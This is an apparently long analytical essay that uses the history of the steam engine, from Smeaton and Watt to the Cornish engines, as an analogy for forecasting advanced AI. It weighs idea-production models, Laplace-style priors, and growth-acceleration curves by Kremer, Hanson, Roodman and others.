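Engineers judged an engine by its duty, the pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle and found an average duty of 5.59 million, according to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844). Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his home and ran 130 tests, changing one factor at a time, according to ICE's *Smeaton vs Watt race to improve the steam engine*. He tried different valve timings, water jets, coals and loads on the piston. By 1772 he had an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, without having added any new principle to Newcomen's design.

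James Watt, who made scientific instruments in Glasgow, became interested in the engine's fuel consumption while repairing a small model of it. He also started with small changes, such as a wooden cylinder and a carefully measured jet of water, but found that he had to choose between saving fuel and getting full power. If the cylinder stayed hot, some of the injected water boiled and spoiled the vacuum, but cooling it properly burned more coal. In 1765 Watt thought of letting the steam escape into a separate cold vessel and condense there, so that the cylinder could stay hot.

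Watt did not get the first full-scale engines running until 1776, partly because they needed more accurate parts than Newcomen's. From 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson had a machine that bored cylinders precisely enough to lose very little steam. People often call this machine essential, but Nuvolari quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought Watt could have sealed the piston with water, as Newcomen did, and accepted some loss of heat. If so, Watt could have built a fairly good engine without Wilkinson's machine, though not a very good one.

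### The Cornish engines

Watt found his first large market in Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines had to ship in coal from Wales. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on fuel. In *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari (2001) explains that their patent also let them obstruct rivals. The patent covered any engine with a separate condenser and any engine in which steam, rather than air, pushed the piston. When Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, Boulton and Watt made it very hard for him to improve it.

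Pole reports that seventeen of Watt's engines in Cornwall had an average duty of 19.6 million in 1793. In 1812 the average for 21 Cornish engines was 19.3 million. People still had ideas for improving the engines, but until 1800 Watt's patent discouraged them from using those ideas. After it expired, the mine owners, relieved to be free of the fees, neglected their engines.

In 1811 some mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. The following year Richard Trevithick put up a high-pressure engine and left others free to copy it. It let in high-pressure steam for the first part of the stroke, then cut off the supply so that the steam already inside kept pushing as it expanded. By 1838 the average duty in Cornwall had reached 48.7 million, and the best engines had passed 90 million.

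Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* attributes this success to people sharing what they learned. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines across the district improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good result in the *Reporter* helped an engineer get the next job. Few engineers took out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents was 9.4% up to 1812 and only 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when its engines were improving fastest. In 1841 the Cornish engineer James Sims patented an engine that came second in the rankings, but most mines avoided it because of the patent.

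Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who made each one or when. They included larger boilers, better pumps and greater care to stop heat escaping. The engineers had no sound theory to guide them. Watt inspected a Cornish engine, whose duty was reported in 1798 as 27 million, and pronounced it perfect. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, which was less than the Cornish average that year. Progress slowed after about 1846, but by then the engines' duty was well above either man's limit.

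### One large step and many small ones

The table lists the duty at each stage. Nuvolari's rule of thumb is that each million of duty means about 0.15% of the energy in the coal becomes useful work.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy put to use |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engines | about 3.8 | 0.6% |
| Newcastle average, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's improved engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
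| Watt's engine, 1776 | 21.6 | 3.2% |
| Cornish average, 1838 | 48.7 | 7.3% |
| Best Cornish engine, 1835 | 91.7 | 14% |

From the earliest engines to the best Cornish one, duty rose about 24-fold, or 4.6 doublings. Counting in doublings is fairer than counting in millions, because each improvement multiplied the duty already achieved. The step from Smeaton's engine to Watt's accounts for 1.2 doublings, about a quarter of the total. Another 1.3 doublings came before that step and 2.1 after it.

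Watt's share is larger if we use the averages for Cornwall. The old atmospheric engines there had a duty of about 7 million, so the increase to 19.6 million with Watt's engines in 1793 was more than half of the progress, in doublings, up to 1838. But Pole notes that the figure of 7 million excludes Smeaton's improvements, which added another 40% or 50%. Counting those separately cuts Watt's share to about a third, which agrees better with Smeaton's finding, also reported by Pole, that Watt's engines did about twice as well as his own.

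None of these figures measures the condenser's effect alone. Watt's engine also had a closed cylinder, a steam jacket to keep the cylinder hot and a pump to clear the condenser, and Wilkinson's cylinder boring helped. The later figures are also a little too high, because a bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds in Cornwall and 84 at Newcastle. So the condenser probably supplied a quarter to a third of the measured gain, perhaps less.

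Watt's condenser could still have been indispensable to most of the other gains. The Cornish engine was Watt's engine, with its condenser, running on high-pressure steam. Smeaton had already carefully tuned the old design, and Watt had found that small changes to it only traded power against fuel economy. Without the condenser, progress might have stopped not far above a duty of 9.5 million. A forecaster who looked only at the measured gains would see steady accumulation and could easily miss that it depended on a discrete insight. Letting high-pressure steam expand was arguably another such insight, though it took decades of small adjustments to get the full benefit. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, credits a "plethora of technological innovations" in the first half of the nineteenth century, and many of those built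 on this idea.

### Why Britain, and why then?

Devereaux thinks the early steam engine needed a very particular use, which was pumping water out of coal mines. By the year 1000 only about 15% of England was still forest, and from the sixteenth century people turned to coal for cooking and heating. They used up the seams near the surface and dug deeper, and by the late 1600s many mines were filling with water. A coal mine was the one place where an engine as wasteful as Newcomen's could compete with men and horses, because fuel cost almost nothing there.

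The textile industry was the next customer. Spinning was at least 80% of the work of making cloth, and the flying shuttle made the shortage of thread worse by speeding up weaving. In 1765 James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once. Mill owners then wanted more turning power than Britain's rivers could supply, and by then Watt's engine was nearly ready to provide it.

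Devereaux argues that the Romans had none of this. They burned mostly wood and spun thread by hand on drop spindles. They had never made cannon, whereas European founders had spent three centuries learning to cast strong metal cylinders. He thinks that even with Newcomen's drawings, the Romans couldn't have built the engine without developing new technologies, and that they would have had no profitable use for it.

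Devereaux's argument about whether the Romans had a use for a steam engine seems stronger than his argument about whether they could have built one. Newcomen's first cylinders were brass and his boilers were copper, modelled on those in breweries, and iron came later. Devereaux admits that the Romans might have cast the parts in bronze, though he says this would have caused other problems. He may also overstate the need for a coal mine. Cornish tin and copper mines had enough Newcomen engines for Smeaton to survey them in 1779, although the price of coal kept the numbers down.

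Rome did have some of the conditions that encourage industry. The essay *romae industriae* points to its huge cities, long trade routes, secure property and centuries of rising incomes, and asks what held it back. As the writer Jason Crawford notes in The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, Devereaux accepts that there could have been another route to industry, but says he has yet to see a plausible one.

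The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could make money in Britain but lose it in France. Inventors therefore had more reason to spend years on such a machine in Britain. Cheap coal helped people start using the engine while it was still inefficient, and engineers at Cornish mines then improved it because coal there was expensive.

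Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to what he calls useful knowledge, which includes both an understanding of nature and practical know-how. He argues that from the seventeenth century Europeans got much better at gathering, publishing and using this knowledge. Torricelli's discovery led to Papin's piston within about fifty years, which supports his argument. The link from Papin to Newcomen's engine is less clear, because little evidence survives of how Newcomen arrived at his design or whether he had read Papin. The Cornish engineers were ahead of the science of their day, but their monthly reports are a good example of useful knowledge in Mokyr's broader sense.

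A third explanation is that Britain had unusually many people who could build and repair machines. Historians can test this by comparing regions. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* reports that several historians think such comparisons are the only way to understand the Industrial Revolution. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), by Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, found that between the 1760s and the 1830s, industry grew most in English counties that had started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill. Being near coal made little difference. This is evidence against Allen's account of where industry grew, but it is weaker evidence about the invention of an engine in 1712.

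Sweden's experience also suggests that drawings and demand were not enough. Marten Triewald, who had built several Newcomen engines in north-east England, built another at the Dannemora mines in 1728. He chose a 36-inch cylinder, far larger than most builders had tried, and misjudged the proportions of the other parts. The engine kept breaking down, and the mine scrapped it in 1734.

Britain may even have benefited from being behind in mine drainage. Miners in Saxony and Slovakia developed large water-powered pumps around 1540, and by 1600 these could drain a mine 700 or 800 feet deep. Nuvolari cites the historian Graham Hollister-Short, who thought England was at least a century behind in this technology. British mine owners therefore had less to lose by trying steam. Another historian, John Harris, thought the lag was smaller and that many British mines were in the wrong place for water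 power.

All these explanations could be partly right, and it is hard to see how historians could measure how much each one contributed, because the Industrial Revolution happened once and spread from there. Scholars can compare cases of farming because people invented it independently in many places. But under each explanation, the steam engine had to wait for something other than the idea of using steam.

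### Another century to the railway

Newcomen's 1712 engine was useful only for pumping water. The Roots of Progress points out that factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam engines widely, and that steamships and locomotives arrived roughly a century after Newcomen's engine. The early engines couldn't produce smooth turning motion, so the best way to run a factory with one was to have it pump water back upstream to turn a water wheel again.

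Engines also took a long time to replace horses. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to haul them to and from the station. The number of horses in the United States rose, and the agricultural census of 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase". Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and machines to get the full benefit.

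Crawford expects something similar with AI, which he guesses will take decades to transform the economy. He is comparing today's AI with Newcomen's engine, which was already useful but still narrow, rather than with a stone tool. This implies a much shorter wait than the gap between hunter-gatherers and the steam engine, though still a long one by the standards of most AI forecasts.

Steam engines needed time to become lighter, smoother and more efficient, and customers needed time to reorganise around them. ASI is defined by what it can do, so a forecast of its arrival should count only the time needed to improve the technology. Engines improved slowly. Their duty, the work done per bushel of coal, doubled about 4.6 times between 1712 and 1835, or once every 27 years. In Cornwall it doubled about every 20 years on average from 1812 to 1838. A technology that doubled its performance every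 year would achieve 4.6 doublings in under five years.

### People who weren't looking

This history makes it hard to use the gap as a measure of how difficult the idea was, because hunter-gatherers didn't spend their three million years trying to build a steam engine. They had no mines to drain, no coal to burn and no metal for a cylinder, so even a genius among them would have had no reason to think about the problem.

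People who wanted an engine built one fairly quickly. Newcomen worked on his for about fourteen years, and Watt took eleven to get from the condenser to a full-scale machine. Papin's piston came 22 years before Newcomen's engine, and Torricelli's experiment about 70 years before it. All of these periods are shorter than a century. They are a better guide than the whole gap to how long AI laboratories will take, because the laboratories are trying to build more capable systems and are spending a great deal of money on it.

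But timings of past inventions are also biased towards success. We time the search for the steam engine because it succeeded, and we start with Papin because we know where his work led. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold, with clear aims and rich patrons, and failed. The need to drain mines was also old by 1712, when Newcomen built his engine. If we start with the Saxon pumps of 1540 instead, the wait is 172 years, and people were certainly trying to get water out of mines during that time.

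### Prerequisites nobody has recognised

Someone who expects a long wait can also argue that ASI has prerequisites nobody has identified yet. Heron's readers could not have listed what they lacked. They might have asked for a bigger fire or a better-made ball, but not for an experiment with a tube of mercury. The people who supplied the missing knowledge and techniques were mostly working on something else, like studying the air or making cannon. If ASI depends on something comparable, spending more on AI research may not bring ASI much closer, because the researchers won't know what to look for.

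The engine's history also has a counterexample. Newcomen's first engine would run for a while and then stop. He eventually worked out that air dissolved in the water came off in the boiler and collected in the cylinder, where the cold spray couldn't condense it. He added a small valve to let the air out. Nobody could have named this requirement in advance, but running the engine revealed it, and Newcomen could test a remedy straight away.

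Whatever AI still lacks could resemble either the trapped air or the weight of the atmosphere. Demski thinks researchers can deal with each shortcoming as they meet it, which fits the trapped air, while Tsvi thinks a strong mind needs many ideas we don't have, which is closer to the weight of the atmosphere. The fact that AI systems already work doesn't settle the question, because Heron's ball also worked and nobody learned about atmospheric pressure from it.

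The human brain is some evidence that general intelligence doesn't require an exotic missing ingredient. Inventors of the steam engine had no natural example to copy, but the brain already produces general intelligence with ordinary cells and about 20 watts, so it is physically possible with modest materials. Researchers may still lack the ideas they need to build it, and those ideas might not take them well beyond human ability.

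The possibility of unknown prerequisites is therefore a good reason for a forecast to allow for a long wait. But nobody can estimate how long it will take to find something they haven't identified, and the wait for the steam engine doesn't help with that. The argument would be stronger if its supporters could name a task that AI should keep failing at until someone finds the missing prerequisite.

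## How long the gap is in effort and in growth rates

Today's eight billion people live four billion person-years every six months, which took the four million people of 10,000 BC a thousand years. If more people find more ideas, people did far less searching for ideas in a Stone Age century than they do in a century today. Measuring the gap in calendar years treats the two centuries as equal. Measuring it in effort makes more sense, but requires an assumption about how effort turns into technology.

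### A formula for new ideas

Economists who study long-run growth often use an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

*A* is the level of technology, or roughly the stock of useful ideas, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The other symbols are:

- *L*, the number of people looking for new ideas.
- δ (delta), how productive each of them is.
- λ (lambda), the effect of adding people. At 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. Below 1 they duplicate each other's work, and above 1 they help each other, for instance by specialising.
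- φ (phi), the effect of the ideas people already have. Above zero, old ideas help people find new ones. Below zero, new ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones.

Whether person-years are a good unit for the gap depends on φ. If λ and φ are both 1, the growth rate of technology is δ times the number of people, so each doubling of technology takes the same number of person-years, whether the people are chipping stone or writing software. If φ is smaller, later doublings take more effort. With φ at 0.4 and λ still at 1, each doubling takes about one and a half times as much effort as the one before, and the eleventh takes 64 times as much as the first.

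The evidence suggests that φ is below 1. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. So even if we knew how much effort went into the steam engine, we couldn't assume that the same effort would produce an equal proportional advance today.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used a simple version of this equation to explain a million years of population growth. He set λ and φ to 1 and counted everyone as a potential inventor. He also assumed, following the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus, that better technology lets more people survive but doesn't make them richer for long. A larger population finds more ideas, which allow it to grow further, so in this model the population's growth rate is proportional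 to its size.

This is faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to a finite total, so the model's population reaches infinity on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that the date would be Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, the world's population is a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

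The model fits the longer record well. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% until 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, population size accounted for 92% of the variation in its growth rate. That figure depends heavily on the last two centuries, and it fell to 62% when Kremer gave more weight to the longer, older periods.

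Kremer shows that technology could have sped up by itself, with population following, only if φ were about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With φ at 4, that doubling would have made technology grow eight times faster, which plainly didn't happen.

The model stops working when people become rich enough to want fewer children. Kremer's fuller version accounts for this: technology eventually grows faster than population, incomes rise and birth rates fall. New ideas then no longer lead to more researchers, unless AI systems can do the research. Combining the ancient record with modern growth rates, he estimates λ at 6/5 and φ at 2/5. With those values, technology can sustain 2% annual growth only if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year.

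### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several populations that had similar technology. His model predicts that the larger regions, which held more people, would advance faster. In 1500, shortly after Columbus reached the Americas, the Old World led as predicted, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, and then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

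If land area made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds are right only if the other differences between the regions are unrelated to land area. But bigger regions tend to have more kinds of climate and more plants and animals worth domesticating, and either could have helped their inhabitants even if larger populations didn't invent more.

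Kremer went on to predict population densities, using the Old World to set the one unknown number in his formula.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's predictions for Australia and Tasmania are good, but they were easy to get right because it predicts almost no change from the starting density of 0.031 in either place. Its prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Kremer can raise that prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

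Britain and Japan are milder cases. Britain lost its land bridge to the continent around 5500 BC and fell behind. Immigrants later brought farming, around 4000 BC, and metalworking, around 2300 BC. This fits the idea that isolated people advance slowly. Together, the regions are decent evidence that population size matters, but poor evidence for its exact relationship to ideas, and so for setting λ and φ.

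### Two trillion years of life

Human effort before the steam engine can be roughly measured in years lived. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 98 billion people had been born by 1750. If they lived 20 years on average, they lived about 2 trillion years in total.

The average lifespan of twenty years is low because it includes the many children who died in infancy. The Population Reference Bureau assumes a life expectancy at birth of only about 10 years for most of human history. Dividing its estimate of births in each period by the birth rate gives about 1.4 trillion person-years. Adding up Kremer's population estimates from 300,000 BC to 1750 gives about 1.3 trillion.

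The evidence behind these figures is weaker than their agreement suggests. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) questions the Bureau's life expectancy figure, reports a failed attempt to reproduce its method, and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million. One row of the Bureau's table also looks like an error. A population growing from 2 to 5 million over 42,000 years, with 80 births a year per thousand people, would produce about 11 billion births, but the table lists 1.1 billion. Correcting that row would raise the total by only about a tenth, so 1 to 2 trillion person-years still seems a reasonable estimate.

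Counting this way changes where most of the gap lies. The table below uses Kremer's population figures and starts with *Homo sapiens*.

| Measure of the gap | Before 10,000 BC | From 10,000 BC to 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 96% | 4% |
| Person-years | 45% | 55% |
| Doublings of the population | 21% | 79% |

Nearly all of the wait for the steam engine, measured in years, came before farming began, but more than half of the person-years came after. In Kremer's simple model, population doublings track technological progress, and about four-fifths of that progress came after 10,000 BC. The long, nearly flat stretch that makes the analogy so striking is therefore much shorter by either of these measures than it is in years.

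### How much of that time went on invention?

Most people spent very little of their lives inventing anything. If between 1 part in 10 million and 1 part in 10,000 of human time went on invention, the gap took between 200,000 and 200 million inventor-years. A field with 100,000 full-time researchers, each exactly as productive as past inventors, would do that much work in 2 to 2,000 years.

| Share of time spent inventing | Inventor-years in the gap | Time for 100,000 researchers to match it |
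|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 200,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 million | 20 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 200 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 million | 2,000 years |

The result depends mostly on the unknown share, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while the other inputs might be wrong by a factor of two. It ranges from "before the end of the decade" to "longer than the time since the Roman Empire".

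The lowest share seems too low, because it would give the four million people of 10,000 BC less than half an inventor among them. The highest share, applied to all hours of the day and night, means the average person spent about an hour a year on invention, which doesn't seem like much for people who made their own tools. An hour a week would give 12 billion inventor-years. But an hour spent trying a new way to tie on an arrowhead probably did less for technology than an hour in a modern laboratory, where a researcher has books, instruments and colleagues.

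So the calculation needs a way to convert a forager's tinkering into an equivalent amount of professional research, and nobody has a good one. It also counts all inventive work as work on the steam engine, including the work that went into pots, boats and better wheat. Someone can get a long or a short wait by choosing a high or low share of past effort to count, and neither choice is obviously unreasonable, so I would not base a forecast on the calculation. Even after we convert the gap to effort, its length is compatible with both a very short wait and a very long one.

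### Starting the clock

Another approach is to ignore how inventions happen and use only the fact that something hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, does this. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first year we consider every value of that chance equally likely. After *N* years of failure, the chance of a first success within the next *m* years is

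m / (N + m + 1)

To apply this to AGI, we have to decide when to start counting the years in which people failed to build it. If we count from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, *N* is 300,000 and the chance over the next ten years is 10/300,011, or about 0.003%. If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, *N* is 70 and the chance is 10/81, or about 12%.

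We can also count person-years instead of calendar years. People have lived nearly 2 trillion person-years since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and will live about 86 billion more in the next ten calendar years.

| What counts as a failed attempt | Failures so far | Chance of success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0.003% |
| Each year since the first farms | 12,000 | 0.08% |
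| Each person-year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | about 2 trillion | 4% |
| Each year since 1956 | 70 | 12% |

Counting person-years instead of years raises the chance more than a thousandfold, even with the same starting date. Counting only the work of AI researchers could raise it further. The rule gives a 50% chance of success each time the total effort ever spent on AI doubles, and a growing field can double that total quickly.

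The 1956 start is much easier to defend than the earliest one, since nobody in the Stone Age was trying to build AGI. But Laplace's rule makes early success too likely, and this matters most when the start date is late. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Some of the people at Dartmouth were optimistic, but nobody should have been that confident about building a machine as capable as a person.

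### Davidson's correction

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He imagined someone who had been cut off since 1956 and was told only how much work was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. By AGI he meant programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

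Davidson kept the form of Laplace's rule but started from a much lower chance of success, based on how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. The formula becomes *m*/(*N* + *m* + *k*), where *k* is the odds against success in the first year and equals 1 in Laplace's version. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, *k* is 299, and the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 falls from 12% to 2.6%. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and computation instead of calendar years, which raised the estimated chance because both were growing fast. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

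Davidson's estimate looks low beside more recent forecasts, such as Cotra's expectation that AI will beat the best human experts at remote computer work in the early 2030s, but it uses different evidence. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, so his method would have given the same answer if they had learned nothing since 1956. He meant it as a starting point, to be revised in light of that evidence. It still has some value because it shows that a person who knows nothing about current AI has no good reason to put the chance near zero, but as a forecast in 2026 it omits most of what we know.

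### Hanson's next doubling time

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version both assume that a unit of effort or time is worth about the same whenever it comes. Growth rates, by contrast, can show progress speeding up. Hanson (2000) put the doubling time of the world economy at about 224,000 years in the hunting era, 909 years in the farming era and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth thus sped up about 246-fold with farming and about another 144-fold with industry. If the next transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

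If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would become several million times larger within a year. Even if such a growth mode began, it presumably could not last long on one planet.

The prediction has also changed a lot. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced an early version of the work, put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one between one month and four years. The later version cut the upper limit for the next doubling time from four years to 16 days, though economic history had hardly changed in between. Because there are only two past transitions to average, small changes in method change the answer a lot.

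Hanson found that the industrial revolution was a smoother transition than the farming revolution because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming replaced hunting. It isn't obvious which of the two a transition to advanced AI would resemble.

### Curves that reach infinity

In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to the history of world output instead of dividing it into separate eras. He built on Kremer and Hanson and added random shocks, so that wars, plagues and lucky periods could push growth off the curve for a while. In his central fit, output reached infinity around 2047.

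Roodman took this as a sign that steady growth of a few per cent a year may not be the economy's natural state, not as a literal forecast, since output can't be infinite. Growth has slowed in recent decades, but he points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He thinks this one could too, but says it's impossible to be sure.

Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, finds a similar acceleration without any economic data. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, starts from 2040 and counts backwards in human lifetimes of 80 years, halving the distance each time:

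| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Schmidhuber's milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | farming |
| 64 | 3100 BC | writing and the first high civilisations |
| 4 | AD 1720 | the Enlightenment and the first steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | commercial computers and spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | personal computers and the World Wide Web |

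He allows each date an error of about 10%. The steam engine of 1712 fits well, and the remaining intervals shrink to zero around 2040.

### Choosing milestones afterwards

Schmidhuber admits that in making his list he may have noticed the events that fit and overlooked the ones that didn't, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence. He imagines a historian in 1525 doing the same thing. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The interval had halved, so the historian could have concluded that history would converge around 1540.

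The pattern might even come from how we remember history. If people writing history give about as much space to the last century as to the two centuries before it, and as much again to the four before those, their milestones will seem to accelerate towards the present, whatever period they write in and however fast or slow technology is changing.

A prediction about a future milestone avoids some of this, because nobody can choose the milestone to fit. Schmidhuber used an earlier list of breakthroughs in computing to predict another radical change by 2015. Deep learning, which *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates to 2010, could count as that change, and so could the transformer of 2017. But a prediction that either would satisfy is fairly easy to meet, since a field as busy as computing will nearly always produce a candidate within a few years of the target.

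Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he expects a new one to take over each time, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. According to Fisher and Severini, much of his data came from Modis, the forecaster who thinks overall progress will level off too. The two men disagreed mainly about when the curve would bend, which is hard to settle with the data so far because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

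### Are the ancient numbers good enough?

World output and population are better evidence than Schmidhuber's list because they don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. There were no censuses for most of the period, and historians' estimates are often little better than guesses.

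Output is even harder to estimate than population. DeLong (1998), the source of Hanson's figures, had estimates of income per person going back to 1820. For part of the earlier record, he estimated income from population growth, assuming that the relationship between the two from roughly 1850 to 1950 also held in the past. His output series is therefore partly derived from the population series, so fitting a curve to both does not provide two independent tests of it.

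Kremer anticipated some of this. If historians underestimate a population at one date, its growth over the following period looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. Random errors of this kind would hide the pattern he was looking for, but he found it anyway, including in three other sets of population estimates. This is a good answer to random errors, but it helps less if historians share the same wrong assumptions, which is likely when they have so little evidence.

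### One curve or separate jumps

Garfinkel also objects that history may contain a few separate transitions rather than continuous acceleration. Growth might have been slow and roughly steady for thousands of years after farming began, then jumped with the industrial revolution for reasons particular to that period.

Kremer's table gives this some support. Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, a world population of 7 million grew by about 0.07% a year. Between AD 800 and 1000, a population of 220 million grew by about 0.09% a year. His simple model predicts that the growth rate should have risen about thirtyfold, but it rose by about a third. Longer averages fit his model better, since plagues and invasions matter less over thousands of years. But even with these averages, the growth rate only doubled from the ten thousand years before AD 1 to the sixteen centuries after it, while the average population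 was about thirteen times larger.

Historians of technology often describe the industrial revolution as a break too. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) places it and the agricultural revolution in a class above later changes such as electricity. The paper quotes Mokyr, who calls the industrial revolution a "phase transition" that permanently changed how the economy worked. If he is right, a curve fitted across the break combines periods in which the economy worked differently, so the date at which the curve reaches infinity means very little.

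Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, accepts that the record might consist of distinct growth modes, but notes that another, faster one could then follow. But two past jumps, as in Hanson's modes, give a forecaster little idea of when to expect it.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson also replies that even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to growth speeding up again, because it has sped up a great deal over history. He adds that if AI could replace human labour, more capital would produce more output, which would pay for still more capital, and growth could accelerate without any increase in population.

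The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this result depends on a knife-edge assumption. If returns to additional capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, output goes to infinity. Models of ideas are similarly sensitive, since a small change in φ can turn lasting acceleration into a gradual slowdown. The exponents for AI research can't be inferred from ancient population data and would have to come from measurements of AI research itself.

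## Insights and accumulation in the record of inventions

Watt's separate condenser was a discrete insight, and the Cornish engineers' later work was mostly a steady accumulation of improvements. The steam engine alone can't show which kind of progress is more common, so researchers have collected evidence on many inventions. Their results differ, partly because each way of choosing cases makes one kind of progress easier to see.

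### Several inventors at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival claims to a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions depend less on rare individuals than on what a society already has. For example, once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was more or less bound to build a steamboat.

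Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 of these "multiples", and he argued that every discovery is in principle a multiple, even if only one discoverer is known. Other people are often working on the same problem and drop it when they see somebody has published first. Merton still believed in genius. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiples, and thought of a great scientist as someone who alone makes the discoveries that many others would have made between them.

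Chance could produce much of this pattern. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. Several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others, even though all the apples are equally ripe. The table compares the expected numbers with Merton's cases.

| People who reach the same one | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's discoveries |
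|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this argument in the late 1970s and found that the same kind of curve fitted a larger collection of multiples. If many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution:

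P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

Here P(*k*) is the chance that exactly *k* people make the discovery, and μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers. Under this formula, discoveries with three discoverers should be μ/3 times as common as those with two, so Merton's figures of 51 and 179 give a μ of about 0.85. At that value, about 21% of the possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 36% would have one, and 43% would have none, at least during the period in question.

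So people can be ready for an idea and still miss it, which is less reassuring than Merton's view. The 43% is an extrapolation, though, because nobody can list the discoveries that people failed to make. The formula predicts too few cases with five or more discoverers, which suggests that some ideas were much easier to reach than others. Alternatively, the lists may credit too many people with the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that they treat a class of devices as a single device, so that several quite different telegraphs count as one invention.

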